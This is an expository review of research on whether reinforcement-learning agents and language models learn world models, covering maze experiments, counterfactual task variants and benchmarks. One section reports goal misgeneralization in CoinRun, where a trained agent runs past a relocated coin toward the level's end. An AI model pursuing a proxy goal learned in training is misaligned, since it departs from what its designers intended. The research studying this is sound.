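A plain cached-value learner also showed some of the planner's pattern in this version of the task. When it chose correctly, it usually already had a strong preference for that choice, and correct choices led more often to a common transition with a win. It then repeated the choice because of that preference, not because of the transition. Controlling for whether each choice was correct removed the false pattern.

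Wang's network received its last action and reward as inputs and trained on many rounds of one task, so it could have learned an imitating strategy. The two-step pattern alone can't show whether it did.

A negative result on the original task would also be uninformative, because an agent trained only on reward has almost no incentive to learn to plan there. The planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and the cached-value learner on 55.8 percent. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found no advantage for planning in its simulations.

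*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that occasionally reverses the links, so that A leads mostly to b. Always responding the same way to where the last win occurred then stops working. This is a better test, but a network trained on many reversals could still learn what to do in each of the four combinations of links and rewards. It would have to track the current links, but it might fail on a combination it had never met, such as both actions leading mostly to a.

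### Objects an agent passed but never had to reach

Lampinen and colleagues turned latent learning into a test for current networks. Their agents moved through mazes made of small rooms and saw only the five-by-five area around them. Each maze contained 20 objects. In training, the researchers told the agent to go to 15 of them. In the test, they named one of the other five, which the agent had passed many times on the way to something else. The five objects that were not training goals differed between mazes, so every object was a familiar goal in some mazes.

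One agent was trained by reinforcement learning on 3,072 mazes, and another was trained to imitate the best routes in 100 smaller mazes. From new starting points, both reached the objects they were trained to reach far more often than the other objects. Part of their success with the other objects probably came from exploring until they found them.

Both agents registered the objects they passed, since the researchers also trained the reinforcement-learning agent to reconstruct its observations and the imitating agent to predict sequences that included its observations. But an agent can reconstruct an object in view without remembering where it is. Testing whether the untrained objects' positions can be decoded from the agents' activations would help to show whether the agents lacked this knowledge or just didn't use it.

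Experiments with text in the same study show that a network can have the relevant information and still fail to use it. Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer on 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols to output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an example of encoding. The network could recite these definitions, and it could encode with those pairs when the definition was in its context. When it had to encode with them from memory, it scored close to zero.

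The researchers then supplied relevant past episodes in the input. They call this oracle retrieval because it avoids the problem of finding the right memory. With retrieval, the transformer did very well on the codebooks, and both maze agents reached the untrained objects more often, but the maze scores were still far below those for trained objects.

Passing the test this way is weaker evidence of a map than it seems. The researchers found they had to choose past episodes that began at or near the imitating agent's current position. Such an episode already contains most of a route to the object, and the agent can follow it without knowing how the rest of the maze connects.

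Retrieval also helped only when training had taught the network to use its context flexibly. In a simpler text task, the network had to reverse facts, such as inferring "B is below A" from "A is above B". Without training examples that showed a fact and its reversal together, the network with retrieval got only about 12 percent of test cases right. The corresponding score for codebooks was about 6 percent. The reinforcement-learning agent likewise needed training episodes with several goals in the same maze. Its success therefore depends on both practice at switching goals and what it remembers about the maze.

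### A new maze in every context

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer entirely on switching between tasks. Each task was a five-by-five grid with a reward in one cell and a new random code for every cell. The transformer received a record of the steps taken while exploring the grid, including any rewards, followed by the code of a starting cell. It learned to output the best next move. Its weights stayed fixed at test time, so it could learn about a new grid only from the record.

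The transformer nearly always found the way from at least six steps away, even when the record contained only one reward. Two ordinary model-free learners, trained to convergence on the same records, did much worse. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shorter one in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random choices.

The transformer seems to compute the direction of the reward and move that way, much as the taxi model used its goal compass. Its behavior looks like planning with a map, which is what earlier researchers concluded about similar agents, but Fang and Rajan disagreed after looking inside the best of their five trained networks. A linear decoder could read the direction of the reward from the second layer, as well as the current cell's coordinates with an error of less than one cell. Blocking access to memories of cells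 near the start or the reward impaired that layer's contribution, while blocking memories of the cells in between made little difference.

This strategy works because every training grid had the same shape. The transformer had already learned that shape, so it needed the record only to work out which code belonged to which cell. Nearby cells had similar codes, but Fang and Rajan report that removing this clue hardly changed the results.

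A second transformer learned mazes shaped like branching trees, with up to 127 places and the reward at the end of one branch. The best move is back toward the root, except at the six places on the path from the root to the reward. While processing the record, the network marked the memories that lay on that path. To choose a move, it appeared to check whether its current place had a marked memory and, if not, to go back toward the root.

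The transformer also handled starting places that appeared in the record only after the last reward. A cached-value learner does badly from these places because the recorded steps all lead away from the reward, so no value propagates back to them. The transformer had learned to reverse a step it had seen in only one direction, which is general knowledge of how moves work.

Fang and Rajan conclude that neither transformer is model-free or model-based in the usual sense. They are right if model-based means tracing the route at the moment of choice. But marking a path by working back from the reward is close to what many planning programs do, except that here it happens earlier. The grid transformer's coordinates also seem to meet the conditions of structure and use, though editing them would test use more directly than decoding them does.

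The behavioral result is less informative about how either network would handle a changed environment. Training over many goals rewarded the rapid adjustment that the test measures, but the links in each maze stayed fixed throughout the record. Momennejad's swapped links would be a demanding test. A record would show 3 leading first to 5 and later to 6, and the transformer has not been trained to prefer the newer memory. It also has no explicit code for the order of its memories.

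### An agent that runs past the coin

An agent can also fail after a change of goal because it pursues a different goal from the one the tester has in mind. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but the researchers put it in random places in testing.

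The trained agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to going right. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The standard agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

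Small changes to the training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The network could therefore recognize and reach the coin, but the original training had not rewarded it for preferring the coin to the end of the level.

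The original agent's low reward is poor evidence of whether it understood the game. An agent whose weights are fixed and whose input doesn't specify the goal can't respond to a new reward, however much it knows about its environment. The original agent's skill with obstacles in unfamiliar levels is some evidence that it understood the game, but that skill could consist of well-trained reactions rather than a world model.

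In Momennejad's design, the experimenter can check for this by asking the learner to choose between 3 and 4, where it has met the new outcomes directly, before asking it to choose between 1 and 2. If it still prefers 3, the new reward has not changed its preferences, and its choice between 1 and 2 is not evidence about the links. If it prefers 4 but still chooses 1 over 2, it has registered the change but failed to connect it to the earlier state. In CoinRun, the corresponding check would be to place the coin one step to the agent's left and see whether the agent turns around.

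## Agents facing blocked routes and altered rules

Researchers can keep an agent's goal the same but close the usual route to it, open a shorter one, or alter the rules of a game. An agent that knows the structure of its environment should cope with such changes. But some agents without a map can also get around an obstacle, so success alone is weak evidence that an agent has one. Psychologists had this problem with rats long before researchers tested neural networks this way.

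### The lamp behind the food

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained 56 rats to reach food by a roundabout route. Each rat crossed a round table, went straight through an alley, turned left, right and right again, and then followed a long path to the food. After five complete runs, the researchers blocked the alley and replaced the rest of the route with 12 long paths and six shorter ones, which fanned out from the table at intervals of about ten degrees.

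Three rats made no choice. Of the other 53, 19 took path 6, which ended four inches from the food's old location. If the rats had picked among the 12 long paths at random, about four would have taken it. Nine percent took either of the two paths next to the blocked alley. A rat that had learned only a series of turns would have had no reason to prefer path 6, so the result seemed to show that some rats knew where the food was.

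However, the only light in the room came from a 5-watt lamp just behind the food box, which stayed there during the test, so the rats could have run toward it. Tolman and colleagues replied that rats running toward the lamp should also have taken paths 5 and 7, from which it looked much the same, but only five rats did.

This answers the simplest version of the objection well. Path 5 pointed at the lamp slightly more directly than path 6. But a rat could have learned that food was beside the lamp, and Tolman and colleagues accepted that the lamp showed the rats where the goal was. Remembering one landmark doesn't require knowing how the paths connect.

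Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested the objection on 60 people in a virtual copy of the maze. After seven training runs, people who had a light near the goal tended to choose paths toward it, with a median between paths 6 and 7. Without the light, the median was path 9, right beside the blocked alley. The median was also path 9 when the researchers moved the light to the opposite side for the test, so people weren't just walking toward the light.

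Other studies also cast doubt on the original interpretation. Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later experiments failed to replicate the 1946 result. In *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning involving path choices*, people in a virtual version of the maze either followed the route they had learned or used the light as a beacon. Giving them richer cues about their surroundings or their own movement didn't change this.

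But someone who chooses the wrong path may still have a map. Most of Wilson and Wilson's participants could draw a fairly accurate plan of the maze, but they often drew the last corridor too short. In a maze with the dimensions of the rats' maze, someone who remembered that corridor as half its true length would place the food about 13 degrees to the right of straight ahead, instead of 38. The closest path would then be path 9, which people without the light typically chose.

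Wilson and Wilson doubt that people used such a map, because the quality of the participants' drawings didn't correlate with the path they chose. But 62 percent of the drawings were rated four out of five, and with so little variation a correlation would be hard to detect. The participants may have had a distorted map that led them to the wrong path.

### Getting around a wall without a map

A trained agent's detour is evidence of a map only if no simpler strategy could have produced it. Without a map, the agent could still get around a blocked route by heading for a visible landmark, reacting to each obstacle as it meets it, or following a wall until the way is clear.

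Wall-following alone can be very effective. The "Bug" algorithm, inspired by insects, heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall, then follows the wall to the other side. It needs its own position and the goal's, but it keeps no map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested a version in virtual houses and gave it the better direction, left or right, at each wall. It reached the goal every time, but its path efficiency was only 46 percent. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failures counted as zero.

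Getting around an obstacle is therefore a poor test. Better measures are which route the agent chooses when several are open and it can't see where they lead, and how much shorter its second trip is than its first. The taxi model's detour test avoided the problem of visible cues because the model received only a list of directions.

### Returning to a goal in a new maze

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, measured how much faster an agent reached a goal after finding it once. The agent had a first-person view of a maze and had to reach the goal as often as possible in 1,200 steps. Each time it succeeded, the researchers returned it to a starting point but left the goal where it was. They divided the time the agent took to find the goal the first time by the average time it took to get back to it. A ratio well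 above 1 means the agent had remembered something useful.

When the researchers trained and tested the agent on the same maze, with the goal in a new place each time, the ratio was generally above 1, so the agent was using what it knew about the maze, though its routes were longer than necessary. When the goal never moved, its routes were close to the shortest possible. This is less impressive because an agent can learn the best move for each view of a familiar maze without knowing how the whole maze connects.

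The agent did much worse in new mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, it took about as long to return to the goal as it had to find it. Increasing the number of training mazes from 10 to 100 improved its score, but a further increase to 1,000 did not. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a general way to explore, and that 100 mazes were enough for it to do so.

The agent was also tested in two very simple mazes with two routes to the goal. In one, it took the shorter route 50.4 percent of the time, because it set off in whichever direction it was facing. In the other, it took the shorter route 42.6 percent of the time, but the results varied so much that this figure means little.

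These experiments tested one network design from 2017, so they don't show that reinforcement learning can't produce maps of new places. The agent also had to work out its position from images, and if it couldn't, any map would be useless.

### Shortcuts through newly opened doors

Researchers at DeepMind gave their agent more help with tracking its position. In mammals, neurons called grid cells become active when the animal is at any of a set of regularly spaced locations, which form a hexagonal pattern. Neuroscientists have suggested that animals use these cells to calculate the direction and distance to a goal. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network to track its own position and found that about a quarter of the units in one layer behaved like grid cells.

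They then built a similar network into a reinforcement-learning agent. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it stored the network's activity there as a "goal code". On later trips, the part of the agent that chose its movements received both this code and the code for its current position.

The first shortcut test was a simplified version of the rats' maze, with five corridors between the start and the goal. Only one corridor was open until the agent had reached the goal once, and then all five opened. The agent preferred the corridors that led most directly to the goal. It scored 124.1, compared with 59.7 for a standard agent. If each visit to the goal earned ten points, as in the training mazes, that is about 12 visits in 90 seconds instead of 6. Knowing its position was evidently not enough for an agent to score well, since one that received its true position in a different code, modeled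 on the brain's place cells, scored only 60.9.

The second maze had three corridors on each side of a central room. During training, the researchers kept the shortest corridor on each side closed at both ends, so no agent could see inside. When the researchers opened every corridor for the test, the agent with grid-like units used the new shortcut. The two comparison agents kept using the longer routes they had learned.

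Practice at trying newly opened doors can't fully explain these results, because the comparison agents had the same training. For the first test, all the agents trained in mazes where doors opened and closed at random after each visit to the goal.

The shortcuts are good evidence that the agent knew where the goal was relative to itself, but weaker evidence that it knew how the corridors connected. The agent had never seen inside the shortest corridor, so it couldn't have learned from experience that the corridor went all the way through. To take it, the agent needed only a sense of the goal's direction and a tendency to try openings that pointed that way, much like the taxi model's goal compass.

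Editing the goal code provides more direct evidence that it guides the agent's movements. In an open arena, Banino and colleagues replaced the code with one recorded at another location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although there was no goal there.

The evidence about the grid-like units is weaker. When Banino and colleagues switched off the most grid-like quarter of the units in the goal code, the agent scored 126.1 in the open arena, compared with 152.5 when they switched off a random quarter. The difference is consistent with a special role for grid-like units, but it is only about 17 percent. They attribute the small effect to training, during which they regularly silenced some of these units so that the agent wouldn't fail completely without them. The experiment doesn't show that the agent's shortcuts depended on grid-like units, because they ran it in the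 open arena.

The researchers used the correct location and heading as training signals for the part of the network that tracks the agent's position, so the agent did not learn to do this from reward alone. They had in effect built part of a world model into the agent, and the experiment shows what an agent can do with that part.

### Blind agents that remember a house

Wijmans and colleagues started with much less structure, using reinforcement learning to train an ordinary recurrent network to reach a given point in virtual copies of real houses. The agent was blind, with no camera or sensor for walls. It received the goal's location, its own position and heading relative to the start, and its last action. Its reward depended on getting closer to the goal and reaching it. The agent therefore couldn't use visible landmarks, though its inputs always indicated the goal's direction.

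In houses it had never visited, the blind agent reached the goal about as often as an agent with a depth camera, but took longer paths:

| Agent | Goals reached | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Bug algorithm, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agent spent most of its time near walls, so it probably used wall-following too. A linear probe detected with 98 percent accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. But the agent's paths were considerably more efficient than those of the Bug algorithm, even though nobody told it which way to turn.

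The agent almost never reached the goal when it could use only its latest observation. Its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, in which it typically traveled 89 meters. An agent that only reacted to its latest collision would not need such a long memory.

To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let the agent complete a trip and then copied its final memory into a second blind agent. They had trained this second agent to use such memories, but it had never been in the house. The second agent made the same trip with a path efficiency of 85.0 percent, compared with 62.9 percent for the first, and rarely followed walls.

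That comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit. When the second agent started with an empty memory, its efficiency was about 72 percent, perhaps partly because the researchers left out the trips on which the first agent had failed. A fair estimate of the memory's benefit is therefore about 13 percentage points. A memory from an untrained network that had followed the same path was no better than an empty one.

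A memory of the route alone might also explain part of this improvement. The first agent's memory kept little information about detours that looped back. If the second agent received a record of the route with these loops removed, it could take a much shorter path without knowing the layout of the house. Reversing that route could also explain why the copied memory helped just as much on the return trip. The second agent's shortcuts through areas the first had never visited are better evidence for a map.

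Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the first agent's memory, showing where it was possible to walk within 2.5 meters of the agent's path. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true floor plan by the total area covered by either. The average score was 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for drawings made from an untrained network's memory. If the drawn and true areas were the same size, a score of 32.5 percent would mean that about half of each overlapped.

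The floor plans and the shortcuts both suggest that the memory held information about the layout of the house, but neither shows that it contained a ready-made map. The drawing network had several layers and had learned what houses look like. When the agent had walked along one wall, for example, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. It might have reconstructed much of the floor plan from a record of the agent's path. This is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require the function that reads a world model to be simple. A useful comparison would be a drawing network that received the path instead of the agent's memory.

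The memory transplant has a similar limitation. It shows that an agent can use the memory to find shorter routes, but the second agent had to learn how. The first agent clearly relied on its memory but may have used it differently.

Two further results suggest that whether an agent learns a map depends on its training task. When the researchers trained a blind agent in only one house, with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest routes. It reached every goal in that house but none in a new one. The researchers also found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with depth cameras. They suspect that these agents can rely on simpler solutions, while the blind agent's task was hard enough to make a map useful to learn. If so, giving an agent better sensors could make it less likely to develop a map.

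### Easier games that agents play worse

A counterfactual variant is a familiar task, such as a game, with one rule or feature changed so that memorized answers fail. If the change makes the game harder, a drop in score is difficult to interpret, because even a player who understands the game perfectly may do worse.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier in HackAtari, their collection of modified games. They report that the performance of agents trained on the original games dropped sharply on the simpler versions, while people's did not. This happened with several learning algorithms and network designs, and they concluded that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts.

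For example, suppose the opponent's paddle in a ball game always moves to the same height as the ball. An agent could learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball and still play well throughout training. If researchers then freeze the paddle, the game becomes easier because the opponent hardly ever returns the ball. But the agent has lost the cue it relied on and may miss shots it used to hit.

The drops are strong evidence that high scores in the original games didn't depend on a general understanding of them, but weaker evidence about what the agents represented. In the imaginary game, the network might still track the ball accurately in its activations but base its moves on the paddle's position. In Beckmann and colleagues' terms, it would have the structure but fail the condition of use. Probing the agents for the ball's position in both versions would help distinguish this case from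 one where the network never learned to track the ball.

Blüml and colleagues tested whether agents could adapt with no further training. A person who notices that the opponent has stopped moving can change tactics during play, and already knows from everyday life how balls and obstacles behave. The experiment shows that people adapt more flexibly than the agents, but this may be due to their broader experience and their ability to learn during the test, as well as to a better model of the original game.

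### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Players who don't plan ahead therefore do badly, and researchers often use the game to study planning.

Some agents, such as MuZero, plan with an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied the DRC agent, a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which has no explicit world model and no separate planning program.

 

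Behavior had already suggested that DRC plans. Arthur Guez and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, found that it solved more puzzles when they gave it extra computing steps before its first move. A network that only matched each position to a stored response would gain little from the extra steps. But this evidence is indirect, because the steps might instead help the network process the picture of the maze more accurately.

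*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* therefore looked for plans in the agent's activations. The researchers chose concepts useful for planning, then checked whether the network represented them. In Sokoban, such a concept might be the direction in which the agent will later push a box off a square. If a probe can predict this direction for every square before the agent moves, its predictions together form a route for each box.

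The researchers also edited the plans inside the network and could steer the agent by doing so, which shows that the plans influence its moves. They needed this test because reading a route from the activations would not be enough to show planning. An agent with fixed habits is predictable, so a probe might forecast its moves from the layout of the maze even if the agent never considered them in advance. The researchers describe their results as the first evidence from inside a network that a model-free agent can learn to plan.

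To make a good plan, the network must have learned something about how pushes change the maze, which is at least part of a world model. The edits don't show how general this knowledge is. A network could assemble routes from patterns that worked in training without being able to predict the effect of an unfamiliar move. Letting the player pull boxes as well as push them would test this only if the agent had some way to learn the new rule. Adding a wall across a planned route is a fairer test, since the agent can see the wall and already knows what walls do. If the route in its activations changes before it takes a step, the agent has found the detour by planning, which neither the rats' choices nor the blind agents' shortcuts could establish.

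## Language models given maps, puzzles and changed rules

An experimenter can describe a changed reward, a blocked route or an altered game to a large language model in one sentence. This makes it easy to test the model without further training, but it also makes the results harder to interpret.

The taxi model learned Manhattan from millions of routes, so tests of its map measured what it had stored in its weights during training. A language model often gets the whole map in its prompt, so the test measures how well it uses that description. Other tests assume that the model learned certain rules, such as those of chess, from its training text, but outsiders can't check how often those rules appeared there. Nobody can list the possible states of most everyday situations, so researchers rely on small puzzles whose answers they can compute.

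Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. On the three-by-three grid, a model could write down the walker's cell after every step and read it back before the next one. A correct answer would still show that the model knows what a single step does, but not that its activations can keep track of the walker's position over a long walk without written notes.

### Routes through imaginary rooms

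In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, turned revaluation experiments into text. One of their prompts describes a lobby and six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $50. The model has to say which room to enter first to make the most money, and the right answer depends on what the researchers change:

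| Change | Best first room |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Room 5 now holds $100 | 1 |
| Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 |
| A new room 7 opens off the lobby and leads straight to room 6 | 7 |
| The usual door to room 6 is blocked, but new rooms 7 and 8 lead there | 7 |

Other prompts used five more layouts, some with dense clusters of connected places, or replaced the rooms with people or objects. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect, for four models that developers have long since replaced:

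| Task (2023 scores) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step route | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Three-step route | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Changed reward | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Changed links | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

In the six-room layout, guessing between rooms 1 and 2 gives the right answer half the time. A model could also pass both revaluation questions there by switching to the other room whenever something changes. The averages include harder layouts, but scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are still weak evidence that a model followed the links.

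Comparing changed rewards with changed links is also less informative for language models than for people. People in the original experiment had learned the links by experience and might have stored predictions that the changes made outdated. A language model reads the old and new links in the same prompt, so its similar scores on the two tasks don't show which kind of learner it resembles.

In the clustered layouts, the models could list which places were connected but often couldn't combine those connections into a route. Their routes went in loops, took several steps to reach a neighboring place, or used links that didn't exist. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans contained a nonexistent link. Asked for the shortest route to a place one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10 percent of the time at the others.

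The models did worse on a tree with seven places than on parallel lines with twelve, so the size of the layout doesn't explain these failures. Momennejad and colleagues point out that the prompts for the simplest layouts gave complete routes, so the models only had to change one step. The prompts for complex layouts gave single links, which the models had to join into routes.

They conclude that their results don't support the idea that the models can plan without special help, and suggest that the models may not understand the underlying map. The conclusion about planning seems right for the models of 2023. The explanation is less certain, because a model that can list every link has the map in some form and may be bad at searching it. The invented links suggest that the models also failed to keep an accurate map while planning.

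### Addition in base nine and chess with swapped pieces

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested models on counterfactual variants of 11 familiar tasks. They describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for the conditions that usually go without saying, such as counting in base ten. A counterfactual variant changes w but needs the same general procedure. (They call w a "world model", although it is a set of facts about the task and not something inside the network.)

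For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base ten. In base nine, the right-hand column adds up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2, carry 1 and get 62. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, but someone who has memorized the usual answers can do only the first.

A model might fail because it ignored or misread the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For base nine, they asked for the number that follows a given one. For example, 20 follows 18. This check serves the same purpose as asking a learner in a revaluation test to choose between the two states where it has just encountered the new rewards.

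These are the percentages that GPT-4's version of March 2023 got right when the researchers asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from one instead of zero | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
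| Finding cards that form a SET | One attribute follows the opposite rule | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

In the chess test, GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops, but it was hardly better than chance at judging whether an opening was legal. Half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50 percent. This isn't a limit of transformers in general, since the chess transformer of Mészáros and colleagues almost always made legal moves in games with shuffled pieces.

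GPT-4's score on base-nine sums rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so it could evidently do most of these sums but usually didn't when given only the instruction. This weakens the base-nine result as evidence of memorization, though a gap of about 11 points remained between base nine and base ten.

When sums grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's score fell from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base ten and from 38.6 to 14.6 percent in base nine. Wu and colleagues also took the steeper fall in base nine as a sign of memorization, but an unreliable procedure would also produce it. If GPT-4 got each column of a base-nine sum right 62 percent of the time, it would get about 38 percent of two-digit sums and 15 percent of four-digit sums right, close to its actual scores.

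Counterfactual variants can also be harder than the original task. To name a note from a familiar tune in a new key, a musician may recall it in the usual key and then convert it, which takes an extra step. But familiarity explains the differences between number bases better than difficulty does. Programmers often use base sixteen, and GPT-4 scored 74.0 percent in it even though it needs six extra digits. GPT-4 scored only 56.5 percent in base eleven, which needs one extra digit.

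Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined some general skill with procedures tied to the usual conditions. They did not test people, who might also do worse at first, but they suspect that people could adapt with enough time.

### Renamed problems and contaminated tests

Researchers can also make memorized answers useless by keeping every rule and changing only the names. Mystery Blocksworld gives unrelated names to the actions in a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. A solver can still find a plan from the stated rules, but the words no longer help it recall typical block-stacking solutions. Similarly, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 and related models became unreliable when researchers swapped the names in computer programs.

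A model that hasn't memorized its answers may still do worse after renaming, because misleading names make a problem harder to read. A useful control would give the model the renamed rules and ask what a single action does. If it gets single actions right but can't combine them into a plan, the names have not kept it from understanding the rules.

All of these tests rely on the altered problem being less familiar than the original, which it may not be. When Wu and colleagues swapped north and south in a task about placing objects, PaLM 2's score rose from 84 to 95 percent. They suggest that its training data included many programs whose vertical axis points down.

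A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training text. Momennejad and colleagues tried to avoid this by adapting experiments that had used pictures or videos. They also referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, which it couldn't do. That is only modest evidence against contamination, because a model can learn from a text without being able to describe a figure in it. The prompts have since been available online, so a newer model's success on them would be less convincing than success on newly written layouts.

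### Two descriptions of the same seating plan

Vafa and colleagues checked whether a model's answers agree with each other, which doesn't require an unusual rule. They applied their compression and distinction tests to puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible, and a new statement is legal if it fits at least one of them.

For example, "C is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from B" sound different but leave the same two arrangements, ACB and BCA. After either statement, A could be in seat 1 and C could not be in seat 3. A model that works out the possible arrangements should give the same answers in both cases.

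The researchers didn't have access to the models' token probabilities, so they asked whether a further statement was possible and let the model reason in writing first. For each of 100 states, they wrote two descriptions and tried five further statements. A model failed the compression test for that state if it accepted any of the five after one description but rejected it after the other. These are some of the 2024 results:

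| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The paper's main text says that no model scored above 40 percent on compression, and its appendix says that none scored above 0.35. Both conflict with Qwen's score of 0.53 in the table. Without Qwen, the highest score would be 0.35, so the text may describe an earlier set of results.

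GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined one arrangement, but its answers disagreed for 79 percent of the states in the compression test. The inconsistency is real, but the scores exaggerate the contrast between the two tests because a state fails if even one of five comparisons shows a disagreement. If GPT-4's mistakes were independent, answering 84 percent of the individual questions correctly would give it a compression score of about 0.21.

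The two tasks also differ in that a fully specified puzzle requires the model to find one arrangement, while the compression test requires it to decide whether a statement fits at least one of several. A model that confuses "possible" with "certain" would often fail the compression test. A comprehension check like the one Wu and colleagues used would help show whether that happened.

Written reasoning makes the failures harder to locate. GPT-4 might list all the arrangements correctly after one description but omit one after the other. Its final answers would then disagree because of a slip in the written reasoning, much as the taxi model's routes failed because of mistakes later in the ride. Reading the reasoning would reveal such slips, provided the model's answer depended on it.

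Scores on these tests depend on both the model and the prompt, and asking for written steps doesn't always improve them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it raised GPT-4's score in base nine from 23.4 to 38.6 percent but lowered it in base eight from 82.3 to 60.2 percent. In the room puzzles, a step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's score for ordinary shortcuts from 0.56 to 1.00 but lowered the score of an older model, davinci-003, from 0.49 to 0.09.

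### Exploring first and answering later

In the tests described so far, the model was given the rules or had already learned them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a protocol in which an agent has to discover the rules. The agent first explores an environment that gives no reward. It can explore for as long as it likes and reset the environment at any time. It is told what type of test will follow, but not the details. The tester then changes the environment or sets a goal in it, and scores only the agent's behavior.

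Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small worlds made of colored cells on a grid. Some resemble video games, and others simulate things like growing plants. The agent can click on a cell, press an arrow key or wait. Each world comes with three tests:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with some cells hidden and chooses the right contents from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes during play, and the agent has to identify the first moment when the change shows.
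- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5 percent, the highest of the five models first tested, all from 2025. The others were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Warrier and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which scored 39.9 percent. It got 55.8 percent on planning, 44.2 percent on masked frames and 19.8 percent on change detection. Developers have released stronger models since then, so this score doesn't show what the best current systems can do.

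As a baseline for the planning score, an agent that pressed keys and clicked at random reached the goal about 40 percent of the time on average, although it had up to 1,000 steps. Opus 4.6 beats chance more clearly on masked frames, where a random choice would be right one time in six.

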